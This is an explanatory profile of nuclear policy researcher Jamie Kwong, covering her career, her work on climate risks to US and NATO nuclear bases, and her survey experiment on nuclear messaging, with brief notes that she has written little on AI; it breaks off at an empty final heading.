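# Jamie Kwong's work on nuclear deterrence, and what it says about emerging technologies and AI

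## Who is Jamie Kwong, and has she written about AI?

Jamie Kwong researches nuclear weapons policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where she is a fellow. She writes mainly about nuclear deterrence in Europe and North America, public opinion on nuclear weapons, the effects of climate change on nuclear forces, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT, in force since 1970, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, advance disarmament and give access to peaceful nuclear technology.

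Kwong has no known publication mainly about AI. The closest is a phrase about "emerging and disruptive technologies" in a collection she edited in November 2026. Earlier, as a doctoral student, she assisted with research on how social media affects conflicts.

### Career

Kwong earned a BA in international relations and an MA in public diplomacy at the University of Southern California. She then earned a PhD in war studies at King's College London on a Marshall Scholarship, through which the British government pays for Americans to study in Britain. According to her current Carnegie Endowment biography, *Jamie Kwong*, her dissertation examined US public opinion of North Korea's nuclear weapons program and won a King's prize for outstanding theses. She also interned at the State Department's nonproliferation bureau and at the CIA. An older biography from the European Leadership Network, which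 works on European security, also lists an internship with the House Committee on Foreign Affairs.

In an interview with Ploughshares, a foundation that funds work on nuclear weapons, Kwong traced her interest to a summer course in Washington. The professor, Wayne Glass, had his students meet officials, congressional staff, think-tank researchers and people from industry. The interview was part of a series on grants from a 2022 funding round, and Kwong's grant was for a project on climate change. She was already a Carnegie fellow at the time but had not finished her doctorate.

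During her studies she worked as a research assistant at the Centre for Science and Security Studies at King's. Her research there included the P5 Process, the talks among the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. She helped organize workshops for officials and outside experts, which led up to a civil society event at the group's 2020 meeting in London. She also worked on strategic stability and ways to verify disarmament at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London.

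Kwong is still connected with RUSI, whose *UK Nuclear Deterrence Network* page lists her as a 2025–27 Deterrence Futures Fellow. The fellowship is a training program for early- and mid-career professionals that RUSI runs with King's and the University of Leicester. The UK Ministry of Defence funds it through its pilot Nuclear Deterrence Fund, which is meant to widen British expertise and build a research base for deterrence policy, according to RUSI's *New Consortium Launch UK Nuclear Deterrence Network*. The fellows are unpaid. Kwong's cohort includes staff of the ministry and of AWE, which builds Britain's warheads. The tie is modest, but readers of her work on European deterrence should know about it.

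### What deterrence means

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing an adversary that nuclear retaliation would do it more harm than the attack could do it good. The defender needs a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. The adversary also has to believe that the defender would retaliate. Roughly, the threat works when the adversary's estimate of the chance of retaliation, multiplied by the damage it expects from it, is greater than what it could gain by attacking. Nuclear damage is so great that a small chance may be enough, but if the adversary puts the chance at zero, the size of the arsenal makes no difference.

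That belief is harder to create when a state is defending another country. Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) explains that the weak point is the parties' different stakes. The protected state is fighting for its existence, and the aggressor probably is too, but the guarantor is not. An adversary may therefore doubt that an American president would risk American cities to protect an ally's cities.

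Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to and including nuclear use. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a confrontation sees an advantage in striking first. It can fail if a government believes, rightly or wrongly, that an attack is coming and that its own forces would not survive it, because waiting then seems more dangerous than striking.

Kwong uses a broader term, strategic stability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, uses it to describe a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to using nuclear weapons during a conflict.

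India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, had a short crisis of this kind in February 2019. A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and a militant group based in Pakistan claimed the attack. India responded by bombing a target inside Pakistan. The next day Pakistan sent its own aircraft, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. Both governments had now used air power, and both faced public pressure to respond. Pakistan returned the pilot within days and the crisis subsided. Fear of nuclear war may well have held both sides back, though nobody can show what they would have done without the weapons.

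### What she has published

On the Carnegie Endowment's earlier *Jamie Kwong* page, six of ten items dated between July 2023 and November 2024 concern climate change. The six include articles, podcasts and an event, and follow from her 2023 paper on the threat climate change poses to US nuclear forces. Another of the ten is a survey of American attitudes to the spread of nuclear weapons, which The Nonproliferation Review published in April 2024.

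The remaining three are policy articles. Kwong argued in War on the Rocks in November 2024 that the United States and other concerned states should anticipate an Iranian withdrawal from the NPT and do their best to prevent it. She wrote in February 2024, after seeing the scars of the US nuclear test program in Nevada, that Washington should take the lead on an agreement not to be the first to test again. She argued in Foreign Affairs in November 2023 that North Korea's closer relations with Russia and its ambitions for advanced nuclear capabilities should make Washington reconsider its whole approach to the Korean Peninsula.

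More recently, in the article *A Nuclear Odyssey at Sea* (August 2026), Kwong and Toby Dalton argued that commercial nuclear ships and floating power plants will not make progress until nuclear and maritime regulators reconcile their rules, the many parties involved agree on who is responsible for what, and the vessels make commercial sense.

Her interests have also shifted toward Europe. Carnegie's earlier page listed the Korean Peninsula as one of her main subjects, while her current biography lists transatlantic deterrence instead. One would expect her writing on deterrence to discuss technology.

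The earliest of these pieces is Kwong's *Response to “Multipolar Deterrence in the Emerging Nuclear Era”* (2023). It is one of eight short essays in Williams's *Next Generation Reactions* (2023), a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) collection in which younger specialists respond to chapters of an academic book, *The Fragile Balance of Terror*. Kwong responds to the chapter by Caitlin Talmadge, who describes nuclear rivalries on two levels, among great powers and among regional states, with each rivalry affecting the others.

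Talmadge acknowledged that this could make war less likely, because two states that fight each other leave themselves open to a third and may therefore hold back. Kwong accepted the point but judged that the dangers outweigh it. When a government sends a signal to one rival, other rivals read it too. South Korea and Japan, for instance, want stronger American assurances because of North Korea's arsenal, and China watches their requests closely. In a crisis, Kwong wrote, such signals could draw in more states or even set off a second conflict. She also expected arms control to suffer, since a state with several nuclear rivals will hesitate to accept limits with only one of them. Most of these ideas are Talmadge's. Kwong endorsed them and drew out what they mean for policy, but did not discuss AI.

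Two years later, in *Unpacking Europe's Deterrence Dilemmas*, Besch and Kwong (2025) considered what European governments should do if American protection becomes less certain. Sophia Besch was then a senior fellow in Carnegie's Europe program. They argued that Europe has to deter Russia, assure its own allies and keep the United States engaged at the same time, and that a step that suits one audience can unsettle another. For example, long-range conventional missiles could make a quick Russian victory less likely, but unless the Europeans make clear what the missiles are for, Russia could see them as a threat to its nuclear arsenal, which would raise the risk of escalation. Besch and Kwong also urged Europe to bring "new and emerging capabilities" into joint planning with the Americans. They did not say whether these included AI, and the only weapons they discussed in detail were conventional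 missiles and aircraft.

### Her record on AI

Kwong came closest to mentioning AI on November 13, 2026, in her editor's note to *A New Age of Nuclear Policy* (Kwong, 2026), which presents policy recommendations by six students in a joint project of Carnegie Europe and the Brussels School of Governance. She listed three things that "pose serious challenges to strategic stability": the decay of arms control, sharper rivalry among the great powers, and "emerging and disruptive technologies", which are advancing and spreading fast. She did not name any of the technologies or explain how they would threaten stability. One of the students, Beatrice Bonaccorso, also included the rise of emerging technologies among four developments that Europe has to face, but she did not name AI either, and the recommendations are the students' own.

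Specialists in her field usually count AI among these technologies. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry, Favaro and Williams (2021) described a shortlist of ten technologies that could matter in a crisis. Three depend on AI: AI-powered cyber operations, AI for intelligence and surveillance, and deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The list also includes hypersonic missiles, satellite jamming and directed-energy weapons. Kwong may well have had AI in mind too, but her sentence would read the same if she had meant only missiles.

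Other sources that would probably mention a specialty in AI do not mention one. Carnegie lists her expertise as climate change, foreign policy, nuclear policy, security, East Asia and Western Europe. RUSI's *Jamie Kwong* profile lists nonproliferation, transatlantic deterrence and multilateral regimes, along with her climate research. The biography on Defense One's *Jamie Kwong* author page lists transatlantic deterrence first. In the Ploughshares interview, she talked about climate change and the P5 Process. The podcasts and the public event on Carnegie's earlier page were also about climate change.

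This doesn't prove that she has never addressed AI. Her articles are spread across half a dozen outlets, Carnegie's earlier page predates her 2025 and 2026 work, and a remark on a conference panel would not appear on any list. But her biographies would probably mention a substantial piece on AI, as they do the climate paper. She may still write one, since the RUSI fellowship's themes include emerging and disruptive technologies and each fellow has to produce policy briefs by the end of it.

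### The social media research at King's

Kwong's other connection with the subject is older and less direct. The European Leadership Network reported that during her doctorate she was a research assistant to Heather Williams, then a lecturer at King's, on two projects. One dealt with the NPT and the P5 Process, and the other was "exploring the impact of social media on conflict escalation".

Favaro and Williams used nearly the same words for *Escalation by Tweet*, a July 2020 King's report by Williams and Alexi Drew on managing nuclear crises in the age of social media. Kwong therefore very likely assisted with the project behind it. Williams returned to the topic with Vipin Narang in "Thermonuclear Twitter?", a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror* that includes the 2019 India-Pakistan crisis as a case. Kwong is not a named author of either work, and it is unclear whether she gathered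 material for Williams, drafted text or did something else. When Ploughshares asked Kwong for the most memorable project of her career, she chose the P5 workshops.

The CSIS collection also includes an essay by Suzanne Claeys on "Thermonuclear Twitter?", which is research by Narang and Williams. Claeys warns about disinformation (false or misleading information spread on purpose) in a nuclear crisis. Her warning could easily be mistaken for Kwong's, but neither it nor the research she discusses is evidence of what Kwong thinks about disinformation.

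## What does Kwong say can weaken a nuclear deterrent?

Kwong has written most about the threat to deterrence from flooding and heat at the bases that keep nuclear weapons ready for use. She has also warned about rivalries among several nuclear states. She has said very little about technology.

Kwong made the climate argument most fully in a Carnegie working paper, *How Climate Change Challenges the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (Kwong, 2023). U.S. nuclear forces have three parts, known as the triad. Submarines with ballistic missiles are hard to find at sea, so they are the most likely to survive a surprise attack. Missiles in underground silos can strike promptly, and bombers give a president more flexible options. Kwong chose one base for each part and used government climate projections for the middle and end of the century to consider how climate change could affect the work done there. She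 calls the results possible outcomes, not predictions.

### Submarines: Kings Bay, Georgia

Naval Submarine Base Kings Bay is the home port of six ballistic missile submarines and one of only two US bases that can fully support them. The main hazard there is sea level rise combined with annual flooding. Kwong mapped the base in 2050 and 2080 under two federal scenarios, in which the average global sea level in 2100 is 3.3 or 6.6 feet higher than in 2000. The Columbia-class submarines that will replace the current ones will be roughly at midlife in 2050 and near the end of their service in 2080.

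On all four maps, the dry dock and the main training building are fairly safe from flooding, but a key road is more vulnerable. The navy appears to assemble its Trident missiles in one complex and load them onto submarines at wharves across a river. Satellite images show one main road between the two sites, with two bridges. An assembled missile weighs more than 130,000 pounds, 1.6 times the federal limit for interstate highways, so the road has to be unusually strong. In every scenario, the river covers part of the road, and that part grows over the century.

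If the road is impassable, missiles cannot reach the submarines or come back for maintenance, which the navy expects its aging missiles to need more of. A submarine may then leave late, or stay at sea with missiles that are due for service. "The issue is really transporting the missiles," Kwong said in an interview for Scientific American's *Climate Change Threatens U.S. Nuclear Strike Capability* (2023).

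A severe hurricane could do more harm by washing sediment into the shallow channel and closing the port. Submarines can exchange crews at sea, but they have to surface, which makes them easier to detect. They would also miss the maintenance that follows each patrol and takes 35 days on average. Britain would be worse off than the United States, because it relies on submarines alone and gets its Trident missiles from Kings Bay.

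In her notes, Kwong gives the chance of a 3.3-foot rise as 5% if the world warms by 3°C by 2100, and 23% if it warms by 5°C. The chance of a 6.6-foot rise is below 1% at every level of warming she lists. But she points out that the observed sea-level trend stays close to the 3.3-foot scenario until about 2085. Her maps also leave out storm surge, which would make the flooding worse. For the Kings Bay area, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *On the Front Lines of Rising Seas* (2016) gave a range of 3.7 to 6.1 feet by the end of the century, which falls between her two scenarios. The 2050 map for the lower scenario is therefore a reasonable basis for planning, and the 2080 map for the higher one is a worst case.

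### Land-based missiles: Minot, North Dakota

Minot Air Force Base has about 135 missiles in 150 silos, spread over 8,500 square miles. Kwong is concerned about flooding there, especially from melting snow. Climate models cannot project how often extreme floods will happen decades ahead, so she used trends in temperature and precipitation, as she did for the bomber base in Missouri. Each range in the table runs from the projection for lower emissions to the projection for higher emissions.

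| Yearly figure | Modeled 1976–2005 | 2035–2064 | 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minot: days above 90°F | 9 | 28–33 | 35–59 |
| Minot: total precipitation (inches) | 17 | 17–18 | 18 |
| Whiteman: days above 90°F | 35 | 75–84 | 86–114 |
| Whiteman: days above 100°F | 3 | 15–21 | 22–48 |
| Whiteman: days of very heavy precipitation | 6 | 8 | 8–9 |

Kwong reasoned that warming can melt the winter snow earlier and faster. The Minot figures are weak evidence for that, because days above 90°F come mostly in summer, after the snow has gone, and total precipitation hardly changes. Her better evidence is from 2011, when the Souris River flooded the city of Minot and displaced more than a thousand of the base's personnel. The water reportedly cut off seven silos by covering or damaging their access roads.

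If a silo lost its road access, helicopters could bring crews but not the heavy equipment that maintenance requires. Some parts of a warhead wear out before the warhead does, and if replacements don't arrive on time, the weapon may become unreliable or stop working. One delay could also hold up work on other missiles, because crews would probably return a missile to its silo before starting maintenance on others. For a time, the United States might not be able to use its full missile force.

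Kwong did not think floods would disable the whole land-based missile force. The air force divides its 450 silos among three bases, and a wet year would probably not affect all three missile fields equally. But when the new Sentinel missile is introduced, each base will go from fifteen launch control centers to eight, so losing access to one would matter more.

### Bombers: Whiteman, Missouri

Whiteman Air Force Base is the only operational base for the B-2, the US stealth nuclear bomber, of which there were twenty when Kwong wrote. On the hottest days, the air force limits or suspends outdoor work, which could reduce pilots' training. Hot air is also thinner and gives aircraft less lift, so a bomber may have to carry less fuel or fewer weapons. The B-2's radar-absorbing skin is sensitive to heat and humidity, but the bomber has passed laboratory tests at up to 120°F, which Whiteman reaches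 only in the late-century, higher-emissions projection. Heat therefore seems more likely to slow work at the base than to ground its bombers.

A flash flood would be more serious, because Whiteman has only one runway. When Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska flooded in March 2019, nine aircraft left before the water covered about a quarter of the runway, and the others could not fly until the water cleared. If the B-2s had to evacuate Whiteman, they would leave their bombs behind, and in 2023 no other bomber base stored nuclear gravity bombs. The air force plans to store weapons for its stealth bombers at five bases, which should greatly reduce the problem. Kwong described the effects at Whiteman as perhaps the most hypothetical of the three.

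### NATO's bases in Europe

In *Climate Change Poses a Hidden Challenge to NATO Nuclear Deterrence*, Kwong, Bartoux and colleagues (2024) applied the same reasoning to extended deterrence. The United States keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel control the bombs in peacetime, but in a war allied aircraft would carry many of them. The arrangement therefore depends partly on the allies' runways, aircraft and crews.

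Volkel, in the Netherlands, has one runway, and its personnel live off the base. A flood could keep the staff out and the aircraft on the ground, even if the bombs were safe. Northern Italy, which has two of the bases, could have 50 to 75 days a year above 86°F late in the century, up from 32 in the recent past. At Incirlik, in Turkey, nearly ten inches of rain fell in two days in 2019. The flood disabled the water treatment plant and left personnel without clean water for almost a day, though the bombs were apparently unaffected.

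The projections are thinner here than in the American paper. For Volkel, Kwong and colleagues expected annual rainfall to be 5% higher between 2020 and 2039. An annual total is a poor guide to flash floods, which depend on how much rain falls in a few hours, although they argued that extremes rise with the average. They conceded that the mission has "some inherent resiliency", because no single hazard is likely to hit all six bases badly. They also noted that NATO relies on American strategic forces as its supreme guarantee. Doubt about whether Washington would act at all is the usual weak point of extended deterrence, and damage to air bases has little bearing on it.

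One possible objection is that talking about weaknesses at nuclear bases can make a deterrent less credible. The authors replied that a wildfire that destroyed a base would do more damage than an honest assessment. In her 2023 paper, Kwong accepted that detailed studies of American bases might have to be secret, but wanted the government to publish as much as it could.

### How the argument changed after 2019

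Kwong wrote about warming and nuclear security in the Arctic for a RUSI blog in December 2018. She broadened the idea in a conference paper, which RUSI published the next year in Dudin and Wiley's *The 2019 UK PONI Papers*. Her main example then was the North Warning System, a line of American and Canadian radars in the far north. Such radars give leaders time to order retaliation before enemy missiles arrive. Thawing permafrost can weaken building foundations, and Kwong argued that if the radars became unreliable, the two countries could not count on them to help secure a second-strike capability.

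By 2023 she had moved from warning systems to the weapons and their bases. She left nuclear command and control to future research, though she wanted the Pentagon to include it in exercises. She also added projections for particular sites and made more cautious claims. In 2019 she wrote that climate change "will undermine" what the radars contribute to deterrence, while in 2023 she wrote about what could happen if nobody prepared. The later paper has much better evidence, but the radar example had more to do with crisis stability, because a government that cannot trust its warning system has less time and less information for making a decision.

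### Do spare bases or adaptation answer the argument?

The triad exists partly so that losing one part does not leave the country defenseless. Kwong accepts this, and in her Foreign Policy article *The Waters Could Claim Nuclear Weapons* she called it "very unlikely" that climate change would undermine the whole complex of facilities and operations. But she argues that small accidents with nuclear weapons can still be devastating, and that more vulnerable forces raise the risk of escalation.

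The second part of that reply needs more support than she gives it. For deterrence to fail, an adversary would have to believe it could attack without suffering much retaliation. A flood at Kings Bay would not affect the submarines already at sea, and the other two parts of the triad would remain. Kwong suggested exercises in which an enemy takes advantage of a climate disaster, but she did not explain why the remaining forces would fail to deter that enemy. Her 2023 paper left the effect on escalation to later research. She makes a good case that climate change could reduce readiness, but a weaker one that it could make American deterrence less credible. The argument is stronger for Britain, whose submarines all operate from a single coastal base.

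Hurricane Idalia passed near the Kings Bay submarine base in August 2023. In *Kings Bay Nuclear Submarine Hub Dodged a Bullet Named Hurricane Idalia* (2023), Kwong wrote that the storm had put the base's nuclear mission at risk. Maloney (2025), in *How climate change could disrupt the construction and operations of US nuclear submarines*, looked at two more hurricanes, in the fall of 2024. The training facility told its employees to stay away for five days during the first, and the base kept only essential personnel for three days during the second. Satellite images showed no substantial flooding. So far, production problems have delayed the submarine force more than storms have. The first Columbia-class submarine was 12 to 16 months late, which Maloney attributes to poor work instructions, material shortages and the pandemic.

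Adaptation is the more practical answer. The Pentagon told E&E News in 2023 that it was already preparing for climate change, and Kwong gives it some credit. The navy has worked on natural barriers against flooding at Kings Bay, and the air force has been raising part of Offutt's runway. But she found gaps. The Pentagon's climate tool ranked bases by their exposure to hazards without accounting for the importance of their missions. Only nine of the nearly 1,000 pages in the Sentinel missile's environmental study explicitly discussed climate change. She therefore proposed that Congress require the reverse of such a study, an assessment of how the environment will affect a planned weapon over its lifetime.

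Kwong argued that money would be necessary but not enough, and that the United States would probably also have to change some of its nuclear practices. Her figures suggest that money is not the main obstacle. She cites a Pentagon estimate that protecting one base against coastal flooding would cost at least $44.65 million, and a forecast that nuclear modernization would cost $634 billion in the 2020s. Political will is less certain, as Maloney warned in 2025 that the Trump administration might halt the military's climate measures.

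### Rivals and new technologies

Other countries' arsenals are exposed too. In 2020 a flood threatened North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex, and in 2022 floods covered a third of Pakistan, including areas where experts suspect it keeps nuclear weapons. Kwong hopes that shared dangers will give nuclear states a reason to cooperate, and that the cost of protecting bases might persuade them to reduce their arsenals. The cost is unlikely to persuade them if it is as low as her figure suggests. She also expects melting ice to make the Arctic more attractive for American missile submarines. Missiles launched from there would give Russia less warning, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

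She was more pessimistic about arms control in her 2023 response to Talmadge, which appeared in Williams, Kwong and colleagues' CSIS collection, *Reactions from the Next Generation*. Besides the miscommunication between rivals, she described a cycle that starts with a state's promises to its allies. To make those promises believable, the state wants a larger and more capable arsenal, and its rivals may then build more weapons too. Some countries without nuclear weapons may start to want their own. If Washington offers to protect them instead, it has more promises to keep, and the pressure for a larger arsenal grows. Her response is a short commentary, and she did not test these ideas against cases of her own.

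None of this depends on new technology. The response doesn't mention AI, cyber operations or hypersonic missiles. In the 2019 conference paper, Kwong wrote that "advanced technologies" were threatening traditional ideas of nuclear security, but she named none. She argued that planners were already thinking about new pressures of that kind but overlooking the climate. In a chapter on AI just before hers in the same volume, James Johnson argued that the technology could speed up fighting beyond commanders' control, and that automated early-warning systems could raise false alarms. Kwong has no known statement on AI in nuclear command and control.

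## What did her research find about public opinion on nuclear weapons?

In *Messaging and the Bomb*, Kwong (2024) found that a few sentences of argument can change what Americans say about a nuclear agreement. About a quarter of her survey respondents changed their answer after reading them. Most of those who gave up a firm opinion said they no longer knew what they thought, rather than switching sides.

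Kwong studied elite messaging, meaning statements by politicians, officials or experts that may shape public opinion. Few people know much about nuclear policy. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, only 30% of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with US nuclear weapons policy. Many political scientists therefore expect the public to adopt the opinions of people it trusts. Kwong wanted to know whether this holds for nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries) and whether some kinds of argument work better than others.

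### How the experiment worked

It is hard to tell from an ordinary poll whether a message changed people's views, because people who have heard a politician's argument may also follow the news more closely or belong to that politician's party. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what each person reads. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, party and everything else, so if their answers differ afterwards, the cause is either the message or chance. A statistical test then shows how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

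Kwong combined this method with a before-and-after comparison. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,143 people online in January 2022 and reduced them to a nationally representative sample of 1,000. They read a short introduction to an agreement and said whether they supported it, opposed it or didn't know. Next they read one argument for it and one against, in random order, and rated how convincing each was. Then they gave their opinion again. They did this for two agreements:

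- The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 lifted some sanctions in return for verified limits on Iran's nuclear activities. President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran resumed some of those activities a year later. During the survey, diplomats were trying to revive the deal.
- AUKUS is a security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in September 2021. Its main project is to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. They will not carry nuclear weapons, but their reactors will use highly enriched uranium, which could be made into weapons.

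Kwong split the sample into four groups, and each read arguments on a different theme: the agreement's merits, its effect on allies, its effect on US security, or trust. The trust group, for example, read that inspectors had confirmed Iran's compliance until the United States withdrew, and that Iran's later violations showed how easily the limits could be undone.

The arguments in the survey came from real debates, and experts checked them. Kwong left out who had made them so that people would judge the arguments and not the party behind them. She therefore tested the kinds of argument that elites make, not the influence of any particular politician.

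All four groups read arguments, so the study lacked a control group that answered twice without reading any. People sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again, so some of the quarter who changed theirs might have done so anyway. An overall shift in one direction is therefore better evidence that the arguments had an effect than the number of people who changed their answers.

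### What changed

Support for the Iran deal fell in every group, by 7 percentage points on average, while opposition rose by 3 points and "don't know" answers by 4. The table shows the changes for each theme, and the share of the deal's original supporters and opponents who gave a different answer the second time.

| Theme of the arguments | Support (points) | Opposition (points) | Don't know (points) | Supporters who changed | Opponents who changed |
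|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merits of the deal | −8 | +2 | +6 | 30% | 20% |
| Allies | −4 | +5 | −1 | 23% | 19% |
| Security | −9 | +5 | +4 | 27% | 16% |
| Trust | −7 | +1 | +5 | 29% | 16% |

The before-and-after change was statistically significant in all four groups. The differences among the groups were not, so the table does not show that security arguments work better than arguments about allies. The survey's margin of error for a single percentage was 3.4 points in the full sample and would be about twice that in a group of 250. Fairly small changes could still be significant because comparing the same people's answers before and after is more precise.

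Opponents of the deal were the hardest to persuade. In the security group, 63% of the original supporters found the argument against the deal at least somewhat convincing, but only about a quarter of the original opponents said the same of the argument for it. The trust arguments were a partial exception, since 10% of opponents switched to supporting the deal after reading them. Kwong took this as a sign that the point about inspections is strong. In every group, more people still supported the deal than opposed it after reading the arguments. She advised the deal's defenders to answer critics and concentrate on the undecided, because trying to convert opponents would achieve little.

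On AUKUS, only the arguments about allies made a significant difference. Respondents in that group read that Taiwan welcomed the submarine plan, and that France, which lost a submarine contract because of it, had called this a "stab in the back". Support fell by 4 points, "don't know" rose by 4 and opposition stayed the same. One respondent who had supported the plan wrote that they needed to "read up on the situation more". Kwong concluded that messages about AUKUS confused people more than they persuaded them, and that governments should explain the project more simply.

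She also concluded that messaging had more effect on opinions about the Iran deal, the better-known issue, than on opinions about AUKUS. In the survey, 29% said they followed the Iran deal very or fairly closely, against 19% for AUKUS. The result surprised her, since one would expect opinions on a familiar subject to be more fixed. Her explanation is that people who know something about an issue can engage with arguments about it.

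That explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to establish it. The Iran deal involves an adversary and divides the parties, while AUKUS involves an ally and at the time did not seem to divide them much. Either difference could account for the results. And the arguments about allies reduced support by the same 4 points on both issues.

Women changed their answers more often than men, and people with less education did so more often than people with more. Among Republicans, 20% changed their answer on the Iran deal and 36% on AUKUS, which fits the idea that voters are less likely to change their answers when their party has a settled position. Among people without a high school degree, 62% changed their answer on AUKUS, but that figure comes from a small subgroup and could easily be far off.

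Kwong acknowledged that people outside a survey seldom hear both sides of an argument at once, and that they may care a good deal about who is speaking. An earlier experiment that did name a speaker, *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022), surveyed 1,219 Americans about the treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, which the US government opposes. It found that the government's criticisms could turn people against the treaty, and so could learning what their social group thought. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that messages can move American opinion on nuclear agreements. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, because half of Kwong's respondents finished the whole survey in under nine minutes, so her second measurement came only minutes after the first.

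### The dissertation on North Korea

The article grew out of Kwong's time as a doctoral student. While still working on her dissertation, *The Public and Proliferation* (2023), Kwong (2021) used examples from it in a talk at a peace studies conference in Oxford.

One of Kwong's sources was a series of polls in which Americans answered the same question about North Korea over several years. The share who called the country a very serious threat jumped in 2017. Kwong pointed out that the jump correlated with North Korea's tests of an intercontinental missile that July and a nuclear weapon in September. But Trump was also publicly threatening North Korea that summer, so the polls alone cannot show whether people were reacting to the tests or to what he said about them.

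Kwong spent much of the talk warning about polls. People rate the North Korean threat higher when the question includes the word "nuclear". Pollsters rarely check what people know, for instance by asking which country Kim Jong Il leads. News organizations run many of the regular polls and ask about nuclear weapons when the subject is in the news, so there is little record of public opinion at other times. Advocacy groups may word a question to get the answer they want. Kwong was describing work in progress, and her dissertation's final conclusions may go well beyond these points.

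In the article, Kwong drew on the dissertation to argue that leaders need public support for nonproliferation agreements because such agreements usually require concessions to the other side. The experiment also makes up for a weakness of polling over time, since the researcher controls what people read between answers.

### Do leaders pay attention?

Kwong argued that public opinion affects policy mostly indirectly, by limiting what leaders can do and making some choices politically riskier. Her main example is the Agreed Framework of 1994, which was meant to stop North Korea's weapons program. The Clinton administration had trouble winning public support for it. That made it easier for Republicans in Congress to withhold money the agreement needed, which contributed to its collapse.

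Elections probably play a smaller part. In her Oxford talk, Kwong said people rarely name nuclear issues as their country's most important problem, so few are likely to base their vote on them.

The Iran deal is awkward for her argument because the support of a clear majority did not save it. She cites Chicago Council polls in which support was highest in 2018, at 66%, the year Trump abandoned the deal. However, Democrats and Republicans were far apart, and Trump may have cared more about his own voters than about the national average.

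Her own findings raise another difficulty. If people take their opinions on nuclear agreements from politicians, those politicians partly shape the public opinion that is supposed to restrain them. Public opinion can still restrain a president when politicians disagree, because the president's opponents can win people over too. When politicians all agree, there may be little to restrain the president.

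Public opinion seems to have a more direct effect on alliances. About two-thirds of South Koreans have consistently wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons over the past decade, according to the Korea Economic Institute. The Institute argues that politicians there are catching up with the public. That support may be less firm than it looks, since Kwong noted in 2021 that it drops considerably when pollsters mention the economic and security drawbacks.

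Americans' views also matter, because extended deterrence depends on their willingness to accept risks for an ally. In *Costs of Extended Deterrence and US Public Support for South Korea's Nuclearization*, Kim and Huffmon (2025) told some Americans about the direct danger that North Korea's weapons pose to the continental United States, and those respondents became more supportive of a South Korean bomb. Kim and Huffmon think Americans would prefer to reduce burdensome commitments gradually, which might leave allies to build deterrents of their own. They did not find that Americans wanted to abandon South Korea abruptly.

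The case that leaders decide for themselves is stronger for arsenals. Page and Ogilvie-White (2020), in *Living with the Bomb*, concluded that mass protest may have helped to start some arms control talks, but had a disappointing effect on the growth of arsenals and on states that wanted the bomb. Even successful protests can have narrow effects. In 1960, the French government dropped a plan to test nuclear weapons in a Corsican mine within months, after local opposition, but it tested them in Algeria and later in Polynesia instead, where protesters could not stop it.

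A leader might have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons within minutes, consulting only a small circle. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found that American national security elites are much more reluctant than the public to use them. He attributes the gap partly to the public's lack of knowledge and interest. If he is right, the world has relied more on leaders' restraint than on the public's.

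Leaders' restraint may still depend on what they think the public wants. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It also affected whether they believed a national leader would order a strike. This is the most direct evidence that public opinion can influence policymakers, and it is consistent with Logan's finding, because people can be more cautious than the public and still be influenced by its views. But the scenario was hypothetical, and a country without nuclear weapons cannot retaliate with them, so the result may not hold for a crisis between two nuclear powers.

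The public's views on nuclear use can also change. Koch and Wells, whose work Kwong cited in Oxford, found that Americans were less willing to support a nuclear attack when they were given vivid information about its effects, or when the risk of retaliation was made explicit. According to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022), people were more likely to support a strike when the president made the decision.

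Kwong's own experiment was further removed from a crisis, since she asked Americans in calm conditions about agreements that most of them did not follow closely. People who fear an attack might cling to their first opinion or follow their leaders more readily, and her results don't show which is more likely. She also did not test the effect of false claims, whether written by people or by AI.

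## Could AI-made disinformation make a nuclear crisis worse?

Kwong has made no known statement on this question, so the arguments here come mainly from Heather Williams and Alexi Drew, Herbert Lin, Lawrence Freedman and Gavin Wilde. Their work suggests that a fake is unlikely to cause a nuclear war on its own. It would be more dangerous if it reached a government that already feared an attack and had little time to check it.

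Kwong has, however, helped write a fictional crisis that includes an AI fake. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) devised twelve crises set in 2029 for *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a study of whether experts can forecast nuclear escalation. In one of them, Xi Jinping dies and a Chinese general hints that the army should take charge. Chinese drones fly over Taiwan, and a torpedo kills 21 sailors on a Japanese patrol vessel. China's state news agency then announces the general's dismissal and publishes a photograph of his arrest. Western news organizations examine the photograph and quickly conclude that AI made it.

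The story ends soon afterwards, before the fake has any consequences. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, experts at the workshop on China typically thought a succession dispute was less likely to lead to Chinese nuclear use, because they expected Washington and its allies to be cautious while Beijing was in turmoil. They were judging the whole scenario, so their view is little evidence of what they or Kwong thought of the photograph.

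### What the King's researchers found

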